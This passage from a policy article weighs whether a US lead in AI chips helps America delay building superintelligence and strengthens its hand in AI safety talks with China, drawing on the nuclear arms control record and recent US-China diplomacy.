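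One of their other examples gives some support to the defenders of a lead. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If chip controls cut China's chance to 5 percent, waiting would be safer for the United States, even without an agreement. A lead can therefore help a government that wants to wait, provided its rival does not respond to the controls with force.

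### Whether a weaker rival would negotiate

Defenders of a lead also think it would make diplomacy easier. Anthropic says the prospects for safety talks are best when the United States has a large advantage, because it can offer China more and withhold more. Bessent made a similar point about the 2026 talks. On this view, powers race hardest when they are evenly matched, because each still hopes to win.

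The nuclear record is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. A country that is behind may suspect that any agreement will keep it there. But most of the world's states later agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised them help with civilian nuclear power. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would similarly share chips and the benefits of AI with its members, while denying chips to adversaries. China, though, is much closer to the AI frontier than most of those states were to a bomb, so it would be giving up more.

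Experience with AI is too short to settle the question. Amodei believed in 2025 that American delegations had found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety. The first talks under Trump came two months after Kimi K3 convinced some observers that the American lead was vanishing, which fits the idea that rivals negotiate when they are nearly level. But the two governments had begun planning a dialogue before that model appeared. A lead would be most useful in negotiations if Washington were willing to trade part of it, for instance by selling more chips in return for limits on training that inspectors could check. So far Washington has kept chip controls out of the talks.
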